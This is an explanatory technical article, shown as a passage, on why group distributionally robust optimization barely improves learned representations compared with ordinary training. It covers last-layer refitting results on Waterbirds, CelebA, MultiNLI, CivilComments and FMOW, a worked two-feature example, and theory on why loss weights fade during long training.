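# Why group distributionally robust optimization barely improves the learned representation

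## Group DRO, ordinary training and the split between features and classifier

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains a classifier to minimize its loss on whichever group of examples it handles worst. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the training data, which can produce a model that does very well on average but fails on some small, recognizable kind of example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) adapted group DRO to large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* and reported gains of 10 to 40 percentage points on the worst group across two image tasks and one language task.

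A gain of that size could come from either of a neural classifier's two stages. The first stage turns the input into a list of features, and the second weights those features to reach a prediction. The network may therefore have learned to detect something it missed before, or it may only be weighting the same features differently. Researchers disagree about which stage group DRO improves.

### Waterbirds and the other benchmarks

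Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built for the purpose, shows the problem in its plainest form. They cut birds out of the photographs in an existing collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The classifier must tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and the like) from landbirds (every other species). In the training set 95% of the waterbirds sit on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, give the count for each combination:

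| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% | 467 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% | 466 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% | 133 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% | 133 |

The bird is the core feature, the property that determines the label in every row of the table. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data overall but not in every row. A group is a subset of the examples, usually those that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four. The two large groups are called majority groups, and the two small ones, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, are called minority groups. A classifier that used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, an accuracy of 95%.

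Real networks do not go quite that far. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way on Waterbirds, and it classified 97.3% of the test images correctly on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. The lowest test accuracy over all groups is called the worst-group accuracy, and most of this research tries to raise it. The rare groups would normally have too few images to measure it, so Sagawa and colleagues spread each kind of bird evenly over both backgrounds in the validation and test sets. (Their averages weight each group by its share of the training data to correct for this change.) Some of the labels are also wrong, according to a footnote in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025), which also uses the uncorrected version.

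CelebA is one of four other datasets that recur in the comparisons. It contains 202,599 celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*). The task here is to classify hair as blond or not blond, with gender as the spurious attribute. Women make up 94% of the blond examples, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

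In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of a negation word, such as "never" or "nothing", in the second sentence. About three quarters of the training pairs with a negation word are contradictions. The smallest of the six groups, in which the second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation word, has only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

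The task in CivilComments is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a gender, race, religion or sexual orientation. Such mentions occur in 58% of the toxic training comments and 38% of the others. Researchers divide the dataset either into four groups, by toxicity and whether any identity is mentioned, or into sixteen overlapping groups, by toxicity and which of eight identities is mentioned. Worst-group accuracies from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

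FMOW differs from the other datasets. Its inputs are satellite images, its labels are 62 types of building or land use, and its groups are five regions of the world, ranging from Europe with 34,816 training images to Africa with 1,582. The problem is that some regions have far less data, not that region is a misleading cue a good model should ignore. The data also shift over time, which *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes FMOW, treats as a separate problem from the imbalance between regions. According to *Suitability Filter* (2025), the training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from several years later.

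### Two objectives

The formal name of ordinary training is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Write ℓ(θ; x, y) for the loss of a network with parameters θ on an input x with label y. Let n be the number of training examples, n_g the number in group g, and L_g(θ) the average loss within that group. ERM chooses the parameters that minimize

(1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) = Σ_g (n_g / n) · L_g(θ)

The right-hand side is the same average split by group, with each group weighted by its size. On Waterbirds, landbirds on land get 73% of the weight and waterbirds on land about 1%, so a model can reduce the average loss by doing slightly better on landbirds on land, even if it does far worse on waterbirds on land.

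Group DRO minimizes a different quantity:

max_g L_g(θ)

Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group, however small that group is. The name comes from distributionally robust optimization, a broader family of methods that minimize the loss under the worst of a set of possible test distributions. In group DRO, that set contains every mixture of the groups. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and the worst mixture therefore consists of the worst group alone.

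Sagawa and colleagues also propose an adjusted version:

max_g [ L_g(θ) + C/√n_g ]

C is a constant that the experimenter tunes. The reasoning is that a low training loss on 56 images promises less about new images than a low training loss on 3,498. In one of their Waterbirds runs, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. With C = 2, the value that gave the best worst-group validation accuracy in that experiment, the adjustment adds 0.27 to the loss of the waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the landbirds on land. The extra term does not depend on θ, so it has no gradient of its own. Its whole effect is to change which group counts as the worst. (In ERM it would be a constant, and do nothing.)

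Reweighting and resampling are simpler remedies that still minimize an average loss but give rare groups or classes a larger share of it. Reweighting multiplies their loss by a larger weight, and resampling draws them more often. Both follow a rule that the experimenter fixes in advance, such as one over the group's size, whereas group DRO adjusts its weights in response to the losses during training. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, where every local minimum is a global one, some fixed weighting always has the group DRO solution among its minimizers. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and without convexity this equivalence can fail. In a constructed example with two data points, group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting ends at 1.0.

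### The algorithm, step by step

The highest group loss is awkward to minimize by gradient descent because the worst group can change from one step to the next. Earlier work on group DRO picked the group with the highest average loss at each iteration, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a running weight q_g for each group and alternates between updating these weights to increase the loss and updating the network's parameters to reduce it. Its basic form, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists in full, is as follows.

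1. Give each of the m groups the same weight, 1/m.
2. Pick a group g at random, with equal chances for all, and draw one training example from it.
3. Compute the network's loss ℓ on that example and multiply the group's weight by exp(η_q · ℓ), where η_q is a small step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Take a gradient step on the parameters, scaled by the group's new weight: θ ← θ − η_θ · q_g · ∇ℓ.
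6. Return to step 2.

In practice, each step uses a batch of examples. *CTC-DRO* (2025), a paper on speech recognition, describes this version of the algorithm. Each step averages each group's loss within the batch, updates all the group weights at once, and then takes one gradient step on the weighted sum of the group losses.

Because step 3 multiplies the weights, a group's weight after many steps is proportional to exp(η_q × the sum of its losses so far). With η_q = 0.01, if one group's loss stays one unit above another's, the ratio of their weights grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 100 batches. This growth corrects itself, because a heavily weighted group contributes larger gradients, which lower its loss and let another group start to catch up. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the error of this procedure shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. No such guarantee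 covers deep networks. The method runs less than 5% slower than ordinary training.

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes group DRO as very sensitive to random initialization and to noisy minority examples early in training, so it keeps the group weights equal for the first few epochs. On a network large enough to fit every training image, group DRO gives its full benefit only with strong regularization or early stopping, that is, keeping the checkpoint with the best validation score, usually measured here by worst-group accuracy.

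In step 5, the group weights affect the network only by scaling the gradient, as *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) notes in passing. Group DRO adds no new data and no term that rewards richer features. It gives some examples more influence than others on the updates to every layer of the network.

### Representation and last layer

Izmailov and colleagues write a classifier as m = h ∘ e. The feature extractor e consists of all the layers except the last. It turns an input x into a vector of features, called the representation, which has 2,048 entries for ResNet-50. The head h is the last layer, which is linear. For each class, it computes a weighted sum of the features, and it predicts the class with the highest sum.

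ERM and group DRO both train e and h together, so the trained network's accuracy does not show which of the two caused a failure. A network that misclassifies a gull in a forest may have no feature that responds to gulls, or it may have a good one but give more weight to the trees.

Last-layer refitting distinguishes these cases by freezing the feature extractor and training a new last layer on other data. Hill and colleagues call any such procedure last-layer retraining, whatever the makeup of the new data. The most relevant version here is deep feature reweighting (DFR), which refits the last layer on held-out data with equally many examples from each group. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced DFR in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.

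1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced training set. This step needs no group labels.
2. Take the held-out validation data, keep every example from the smallest group, and draw a random subset of the same size from each of the others. On Waterbirds this gives 133 images per group, or 532 in all.
3. Freeze the feature extractor, compute the representation of each of these images, and rescale every feature to mean zero and standard deviation one.
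4. Discard the old head and fit a logistic regression from the features to the labels, with an ℓ1 penalty, which charges for the absolute size of each weight and so drives many weights to exactly zero.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times with different random subsets, and average the ten sets of weights. The average is the new head.

Step 4 includes a penalty because Waterbirds provides only 532 images to fit 2,048 weights, and a fit without one would overfit. The penalty's strength is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues choose it by fitting on half of the validation set and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half, then refit on the whole set. The averaging in step 5 makes use of images that any single draw leaves out. On CelebA, one fit gave 85% worst-group accuracy and the average of three gave 88.6%.

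DFR assumes, as Delzer and Bender state, that ERM extracts the core features but the head weights the spurious one too heavily. Refitting the head repairs the model if this assumption is true, but cannot help much if it is false, because a linear layer can only reweight what the representation already contains. DFR performs about as well as group DRO on the standard benchmarks, even though it needs group labels only on the held-out data and group DRO needs them on every training and validation example.

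### A worked example with two features

A model small enough to solve by hand shows the two kinds of improvement separately. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The representation has two features. The core feature is y plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1, so its sign usually matches the label but is often wrong. The spurious feature s has no noise. It equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the other 5%, which is the same correlation as between background and bird type in Waterbirds. The majority consists of the cases with s = y, and the minority of those with s = −y.

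The best head under average loss adds up the evidence from each feature as log-odds, the logarithm of how much more probable +1 is than −1. For the core feature, the two bell curves centered on +1 and −1 give log-odds of exactly 2 × core. For the spurious feature, the odds are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, and the logarithm of 19 is 2.94. The ERM head therefore computes

score = 2 · core + 2.94 · s

and predicts +1 when the score is positive. Take a case with y = +1 and call the noise ε. In the majority the score is 2(1 + ε) + 2.94 = 4.94 + 2ε, which is negative only if ε falls below −2.47. That happens less than 1% of the time, so majority accuracy is about 99%. In the minority the score is 2(1 + ε) − 2.94 = −0.94 + 2ε. Now the noise has to exceed +0.47 to rescue the prediction, and it does so in 32% of cases. Overall accuracy is 96%, and nearly seven in ten minority cases come out wrong.

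The core feature is fine. A head that gives s zero weight (score = 2 · core) is correct whenever ε > −1, which happens 84% of the time in both the majority and minority groups. Switching to this head raises worst-group accuracy from 32% to 84% without changing the representation.

The losses show why the two objectives choose different heads:

| Head | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
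|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 · core + 2.94 · s | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.12 | 1.61 |
| 2 · core | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

ERM selects the first head because its average loss is lower (0.12 versus 0.36). Group DRO selects the second because its worst-group loss is lower (0.36 versus 1.61). Suppose group DRO starts from the ERM head, with equal weight on the majority and minority groups and η_q = 0.1. If the losses stayed fixed, ten updates would raise the minority's share of the group weight from 50% to 83%. But the head's weight on s shrinks during training, which brings the two losses closer together. They become equal when the weight on s reaches zero, and by then the group weights have returned to 50% each. DFR produces the same head without adaptive weights, because s agrees with y exactly half the time in a balanced sample, so its log-odds are zero and the regression gives it zero weight.

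With this representation, 84% is also the highest accuracy any head can reach on its worse group, because s helps one group only as much as it harms the other, and the core feature alone is right 84% of the time. Raising that limit requires a better core feature. If a better feature extractor cut the standard deviation of its noise from 1 to 0.8, the core-only head would succeed whenever the noise was less than 1.25 standard deviations below its mean, and the limit would rise to 89%.

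The two changes can occur separately or together. With the lower noise, the ERM head puts a weight of 3.13 on the core feature and still 2.94 on s, which gives four combinations:

| Noise in core feature | Head | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | ERM | 99% | 32% |
| 1.0 | Ignores s | 84% | 84% |
| 0.8 | ERM | 99% | 53% |
| 0.8 | Ignores s | 89% | 89% |

Better features raise minority accuracy from 32% to 53% even when the head stays biased, and a better head raises it to 84% even when the features stay the same. Higher worst-group accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether the features or the head improved. Fitting a head on balanced data for both models removes this ambiguity, because equal representations then score the same, while a better one scores 89% rather than 84%. In this small model the features were fixed by assumption, so group DRO could change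 only the head. In a real network its gradients also reach the feature extractor, so it could improve the features, the head or both.

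## The case that group DRO mainly reweights existing features

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed that networks that rely on the background already have good features on the standard benchmarks, and that the fault lies in the last layer. Researchers had often blamed the features and tried to improve them by training the whole network differently. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021), for example, presents group DRO as a way to "learn robust features that generalize to both minority and majority groups". If Kirichenko and colleagues are right, most of group DRO's advantage over standard training should disappear once both networks get a new last layer fitted in the same way. Izmailov and colleagues, a team that includes all three researchers from the Kirichenko paper, ran that comparison.

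### ERM features with a new last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks with ERM, refit the last layer with DFR, and set the resulting worst-group accuracies (in percent) beside those of group DRO:

| Dataset | ERM | ERM features, last layer refit | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments (16 groups) | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

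Refitting adds between 9 and 41 points without changing the features. It recovers all or nearly all of group DRO's gain over ERM on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, and about three quarters of it on MultiNLI.

The comparison slightly favors DFR, because DFR fits its last layer on validation data that group DRO uses only for choosing settings. On Waterbirds, that data includes 133 waterbirds on land that group DRO never trains on. A second version of the experiment removes this advantage and makes the test much harder for ERM. Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from the feature extractor's training data, which left no landbirds on water, no waterbirds on land and no blond men. They then fitted the last layer on a balanced subset of the training set that included minority examples, and used the validation set only for tuning, as group DRO does.

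Before refitting, the ERM networks trained without minority examples had very low worst-group accuracy on three of the four datasets: 31.9% on Waterbirds, 21.7% on CelebA and 8.4% on CivilComments, where every remaining toxic comment mentioned an identity and no remaining non-toxic comment did. On MultiNLI, removing the minority examples made almost no difference (66.0% against 65.9%). After refitting, the same features gave worst-group accuracy of 89.9% on Waterbirds, 89.0% on CelebA, 73.0% on MultiNLI and 66.5% on CivilComments.

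This result is probably the hardest to reconcile with the idea that group DRO produces better features. Group DRO affects the features mainly by giving minority examples more influence. Here those examples had no influence on the features, yet on the two image datasets a classifier built on those features came within 1.5 points of group DRO. The gaps were larger on the text datasets, at 4.7 points on MultiNLI and 3.4 on CivilComments, so minority examples may improve the features there. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) lists training without minority groups as a case in which DFR fails completely. DFR did not fail on these four benchmarks, although it can on harder synthetic tasks where the spurious feature predicts the label perfectly.

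When the last layer was fitted on training examples, features learned without any minority examples outperformed features learned with them, by 89.0% to 80.7% on CelebA and 66.5% to 58.0% on CivilComments. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to a shift between training and test features. A network that has already fitted its few minority training examples represents them differently from new ones, so a last layer fitted on them receives unfamiliar features at test time. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 75.2% when they refit the last layer on images the network had already trained on, and 89.6% when they refit it on the 30% of training images they had set aside.

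The last layer needs to be refit on data in which the spurious feature no longer helps predict the label. Hill and colleagues found that refitting on held-out data with the same group proportions as the training set does not improve on ERM, so new data alone do not explain the gain.

All of these results pass through a new last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues also ran a test that leaves the original one in place. They put the Waterbirds birds on a plain grey background and showed the images to networks that had trained on birds with scenery:

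| Training data | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% of images | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches bird in 95% of images | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches bird in every image | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Raising the match between birds and backgrounds from 50% to the usual 95% lowers the network's score by 18 points on ordinary images but by one point on images of the birds alone. The network in the third row misclassifies most images in its worst group, yet it recognizes the birds about as well as the other networks do when the background is removed. The pattern also held when the task was reversed, with the background as the label and the bird as the spurious feature.

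The last layer's scores suggest why. For a full image, the score was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, the same additive form as 2 · core + 2.94 · s in the two-feature model. A gull in a forest gets the wrong label because the background's term outweighs the bird's term, which is still present.

### Refitting every method

ERM features with a new last layer can match group DRO, but group DRO's own features might still be better, since a new last layer could raise their accuracy too. Izmailov and colleagues therefore trained networks with ERM, class reweighting (drawing each class equally often), group reweighting (drawing each group equally often) and group DRO, and measured worst-group accuracy before and after refitting each network's last layer with DFR. For Waterbirds, CelebA and FMOW they used ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection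 of labeled photographs. For text they used BERT, a pretrained language network.

The table compares ERM with early-stopped group DRO on the five datasets where both could be run. CivilComments has four groups here, so its figures are not comparable with the 70% above.

| Dataset | ERM: as trained → refit | Group DRO: as trained → refit | Group DRO's advantage before refitting | Advantage after refitting |
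|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 → 91.1 | 90.7 → 89.9 | +21.8 | −1.2 |
| CelebA | 44.0 → 89.4 | 90.6 → 91.1 | +46.6 | +1.7 |
| FMOW | 31.4 → 41.6 | 33.1 → 42.5 | +1.7 | +0.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 → 72.6 | 73.5 → 73.3 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 → 78.8 | 80.4 → 77.3 | +19.4 | −1.5 |

Averaged over the five datasets, group DRO's advantage falls from 19.1 points to 0.1.

The simpler methods behave the same way. With early stopping, group reweighting beat ERM by 8.5 points on Waterbirds, 39.7 on CelebA and 13.7 on CivilComments, but after refitting the differences were −0.4, +0.4 and −1.8. Class reweighting beat ERM by 5.6, 32.8 and 17.9 points on the same datasets, and after refitting the differences were −2.0, +0.2 and −1.9. Without early stopping, group reweighting seems to have done some harm on CelebA, where its features reached 85.4% after refitting, four points below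 ERM's.

The sixth dataset, CXR-14, consists of chest X-rays, and the task is to detect a collapsed lung. Many of the sick patients already have a chest drain, which treats the condition, so a network can detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. The training data do not record who has a drain, which rules out group DRO and group reweighting. Izmailov and colleagues instead compared ERM with class reweighting, using DenseNet-121, another image network pretrained on ImageNet. They scored both methods by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. They computed it separately for sick patients with and without a drain and took the lower value. Class reweighting led by 2.5 points before refitting (71.3 against 68.8) and by 0.9 after it (72.5 against 71.6). This evidence is weaker than the rest because no healthy patient in the data has a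 drain, so they could not build a balanced set and refitted on all the validation data instead.

The near tie between ERM and group DRO after refitting is meaningful because refitted scores vary widely across networks. On MultiNLI, Izmailov and colleagues got 45.4% after refitting a BERT network that had started from random weights, 73.8% with the usual pretrained BERT, and 84.8% with DeBERTa-Large, a stronger language network. The difference between ERM and group DRO is very small compared with these gaps.

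### What refitting does to group DRO

If group DRO is accurate because its last layer weights the features well, refitting that layer should not help. Izmailov and colleagues refit the last layer of many group DRO runs with different settings and found that the best ones did not improve. In the table above, refitting changes the accuracy of early-stopped group DRO by −0.8 points on Waterbirds, +0.5 on CelebA, −0.2 on MultiNLI and −3.1 on CivilComments. Refitting ERM adds between 5 and 45 points on those datasets.

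FMOW is only an apparent exception, since refitting raises group DRO by 9.4 points and ERM by 10.2. The validation and test images are both more recent than the training images, so a last layer fitted on validation data adapts to the newer images whether the network was trained with group DRO or ERM.

The failure to improve could, by itself, mean that the network has both better features and a good last layer. That is unlikely, because the refit ERM networks reach nearly the same accuracy with ordinary features.

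More evidence comes from what happens when training goes on too long. Izmailov and colleagues compared the early-stopped checkpoint of group DRO with the final one:

| Dataset | Early-stopped, as trained | Final, as trained | Early-stopped, refit | Final, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.7 | 68.5 | 89.9 | 88.2 |
| CelebA | 90.6 | 66.3 | 91.1 | 90.4 |
| FMOW | 33.1 | 30.2 | 42.5 | 40.3 |
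| MultiNLI | 73.5 | 70.1 | 73.3 | 71.8 |
| CivilComments | 80.4 | 70.6 | 77.3 | 80.2 |

By the end of training on Waterbirds, group DRO has lost its entire advantage over ERM, scoring 68.5% to ERM's 68.9%. Sagawa and colleagues had already traced this kind of failure to overfitting. Once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, the loss is close to zero in all groups, so group DRO has little left to balance. The refit columns show that most of the damage is in the last layer. Early stopping adds 22 points on Waterbirds and 24 on CelebA with the original last layer, but less than two points on either when the last layer is refit. FMOW fits this pattern poorly, because early stopping adds only 2.9 points before refitting and still adds 2.2 after.

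ERM features are even steadier. On every dataset, their score after refitting comes close to its best within five passes through the training data, and further training changes it little. Nguyen and colleagues followed one ERM network on Waterbirds and also found that its features improved much less than its worst-group accuracy. Between an early checkpoint and one about fifty passes later, worst-group validation accuracy rose from 13.5% to 55%, while the test accuracy of a refit last layer rose only from 85.5% to 89.7%. Worst-group accuracy before refitting is evidently a poor guide to the quality of a network's features.

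### Tuning, noise and the MultiNLI gap

The tuning favored group DRO. Izmailov and colleagues searched over learning rate, weight decay and the constant C for group DRO (18 combinations on Waterbirds) and picked the run with the best worst-group validation accuracy. They did not tune ERM for worst-group accuracy and used its final checkpoint. Group DRO's features were still no better than ERM's. However, the group DRO runs were selected by the accuracy of the full model with its original last layer, so a run with better features but a worse last layer could have been passed over.

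Noise is a bigger problem. The figures for ERM, and for group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA, come with a spread over three runs, but group DRO's figures on FMOW, MultiNLI and CivilComments have no error bars. We therefore can't tell whether its differences from refit ERM on those three datasets (+0.9, +0.7 and −1.5 points) would hold up in a repeat. Switching from early-stopped to final group DRO checkpoints reverses all three signs, to −1.3, −0.8 and +1.4. Group DRO scores higher at both checkpoints only on CelebA (+1.7 and +1.0), and lower at both only on Waterbirds (−1.2 and −2.9).

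The CelebA gain may well be real. After refitting, worst-group accuracy was 91.1% for group DRO (standard deviation 0.1) and 89.4% for ERM (standard deviation 0.9), but each figure comes from only three runs. Sagawa and colleagues also put the uncertainty from the limited number of test images at 2.3 points for this dataset, although some of that cancels when two networks are tested on the same images. If the gain is real, it accounts for about 4% of group DRO's original 46.6-point advantage. It would also remove about a sixth of the worst-group errors that remain after refitting on ERM's features, which might matter to someone using the classifier.

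The CivilComments result is uncertain for a different reason. Refitting the last layer with DFR lowered early-stopped group DRO from 80.4% to 77.3%, so DFR evidently did not find the best last layer for those features. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the method. Using group DRO's original last layer instead changes the difference from −1.5 to +1.6 points, which is still small compared with 19.4.

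MultiNLI is the most serious challenge to this view. Izmailov and colleagues' group DRO run reached 73.5% worst-group accuracy, but Sagawa and colleagues had reported 77.7%, so the group DRO network in Izmailov and colleagues' comparison may have been unusually weak. Refit ERM features fall short of Sagawa and colleagues' figure by 3.0 points in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment and by 5.1 in Izmailov and colleagues'. A gap of that size could mean that group DRO learns something about negation and entailment that ERM misses.

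Nguyen and colleagues' results point to the last layer instead. Like DFR, their method keeps ERM's features and fits a new last layer, but it uses group DRO rather than logistic regression on a balanced subset. It reached 77.4% on MultiNLI when the last layer was fit on half of the validation set, and 77.9% when it was fit on 30% of the training set, held back from the feature extractor. ERM features can therefore support the accuracy of the published group DRO network. In a comparison on one fixed set of features, group DRO gave 78.0%, reweighting 67.0% and subsampling 64.0%. Changing only how the last layer was fit moved the result by 14 points, so a gap of three to five points is not evidence of better features, though it does suggest that group DRO is a good way to fit a last layer.

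The same researchers trained three feature extractors on Waterbirds, using ERM, reweighting and group DRO, and gave each the same kind of refit. ERM's features reached 90.2%, reweighting's 88.8% and group DRO's 88.6%. These figures have no error bars, and similar runs in the paper vary by about a point, so they don't prove that ERM's features are better. They do make a large hidden advantage for group DRO unlikely, and they come from a separate team using a different refitting method.

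One might still expect group DRO to do better when it can adjust every layer. Nguyen and colleagues tried this too, starting from an ERM network and continuing with group DRO on the held-back 30% of the training data:

| Dataset | Group DRO on the last layer only | Group DRO on the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.2 | 79.8 |
| CelebA | 90.4 | 78.3 |
| MultiNLI | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| CivilComments | 69.1 | 69.1 |

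Updating the whole network was worse on three datasets and no better on the fourth, even after a search for suitable regularization. The likely reason is overfitting, because the held-back part of Waterbirds contains only 18 waterbirds on land.

The argument also assumes that ERM learns the core feature, a limit that rerunning these benchmarks could not remove. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) calls that assumption tenuous and analyzes a small network in which a simple shortcut prevents ordinary training from learning the core feature, even with an amount of data that would suffice if the shortcut were absent.

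On the benchmarks where researchers refit both networks, group DRO's features never led ERM's by more than 1.7 points and trailed by as much as 2.9, while group DRO as a complete method led by up to 46.6. These results suggest that group DRO barely improves the representation on these datasets when training starts from a pretrained network, though it may still change it. On Waterbirds, its late features reach 88.2% after refitting, compared with 91.1% for ERM's, which suggests that group DRO made the representation worse. Even networks with equal scores may have quite different features, because the score measures only how well a linear layer can recover the label from them in the worst group.

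## The case that reweighted losses end where ordinary training ends

The refitting experiments compare representations and set the original last layers aside. A line of theory makes the stronger prediction that group DRO and ERM should end with nearly the same network, including both the features and the last layer, if the network can fit all of its training data and training runs long enough.

### Weights that fade during training

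This line of research began with *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019). They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They multiplied the loss on one class by a fixed weight, varying the ratio between the two classes' weights from 256:1 to 1:256 across runs, and counted how many test images each network labeled as dogs. Early in training, the networks predicted the class with the larger weight far more often. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images labeled as dogs had no clear relation to the weights.

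Networks trained with different weightings also mostly agreed on individual images. For each of 17 weightings, Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine random starts, and on average 82% of the weightings gave a test image the same label. Among networks with the same weighting but different random starts, the figure was 78%. The majority vote removes some randomness from the 82% figure, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the weighting evidently had little effect on the final predictions.

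BERT behaved the same way on paraphrase detection, though slowly. Practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes over the training data, but the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to wear off. In every experiment, the predictions began to converge only long after the network had classified every training example correctly.

Byrd and Lipton also found exceptions. An L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the parameters to the loss, restored part of the loss weights' effect, while dropout, another regularizer, did not. Discarding examples of one class, instead of giving them less weight, clearly changed the predictions. In a residual network with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, the weights still had an effect after 1,000 passes, but not when the normalization was removed. The ResNet-50s in the Waterbirds and CelebA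 experiments also have batch normalization, so the weights' effect may fade more slowly or less completely there.

### Why the weights stop mattering

Take a linear classifier and suppose the data are separable, meaning that some setting of its parameters classifies every training example correctly. An example's margin is its score, with the sign arranged so that positive means correct. When the margin m is large, the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), and a loss weight c turns it into

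c · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln c))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as subtracting ln 256, about 5.5, from the margin. On separable data, this subtraction matters less as training continues. Once the model classifies every example correctly, doubling all the parameters doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so gradient descent keeps increasing the margins. Subtracting 5.5 is a large change when margins are around 5, but a trivial one when they are in the hundreds.

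An example with two training points illustrates this. The positive example is at x = 1, and the negative one, at x = −1, has 256 times the weight. The score is a·x + b, and both parameters start at zero. With the exponential loss and very small steps, b settles at −2.77, half of −ln 256, while a grows with the logarithm of training time. The boundary, where the score is zero, is at x = 2.77/a. It reaches 0.28 after about 690 units of time (steps multiplied by step size) and 0.14 after about 15 million. It approaches 0, the midpoint between the examples, where equal weights would have placed it from the start.

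The midpoint is the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Byrd and Lipton took their hypothesis from a proof by Soudry and colleagues that gradient descent on separable data tends toward this boundary in linear classifiers. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) give a short argument for why loss weights cannot change it. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and the copies are all at the same point, so the maximum-margin boundary does not move.

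Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the general version for fixed positive weights. The distance between the classifier's direction and the maximum-margin direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps. The weights change only the constant in the numerator, so they affect how fast training approaches the limit but not the limit itself. On data that no linear classifier can separate, however, the weights have a permanent effect, because some examples must stay misclassified and the weights determine which errors add most to the loss.

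For nonlinear networks, Xu and colleagues show that as an explicit penalty on the parameters shrinks to zero, the best solution reaches the same largest margin however the training examples are weighted. This result is weaker than the linear one because two networks can have equal margins but different boundaries between the training points.

### The extension to group DRO

Group DRO changes its weights at every step, so results about fixed weights do not cover it. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, define a broader class of methods, which at step t minimize

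Σᵢ qᵢ(t) · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The weights qᵢ(t) add up to one and may depend on the training so far. ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all fit this description. The main theorems require each weight to converge to a positive limit. This is plausible for group DRO, because a group's weight depends on the running total of its losses, and the totals level off if the losses vanish quickly enough.

The proof is easiest for a linear model f(x) = θ·x with the squared loss and more parameters than training examples.

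1. Each gradient step changes θ by −η · Σᵢ qᵢ(t) · (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) · xᵢ, which is a weighted sum of the training inputs.
2. However long training runs, θ therefore differs from its starting point only by some combination of x₁, …, xₙ. The weights affect which combination it has reached at a given step.
3. If no training input is a combination of the others, exactly one such θ fits all n labels. If the training loss goes to zero, θ must converge to it.

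For example, if a model has three parameters and its training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), no weighting can change the third parameter, and fitting the two labels determines the first two. Zhai and colleagues also checked the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same values for the 784 parameters.

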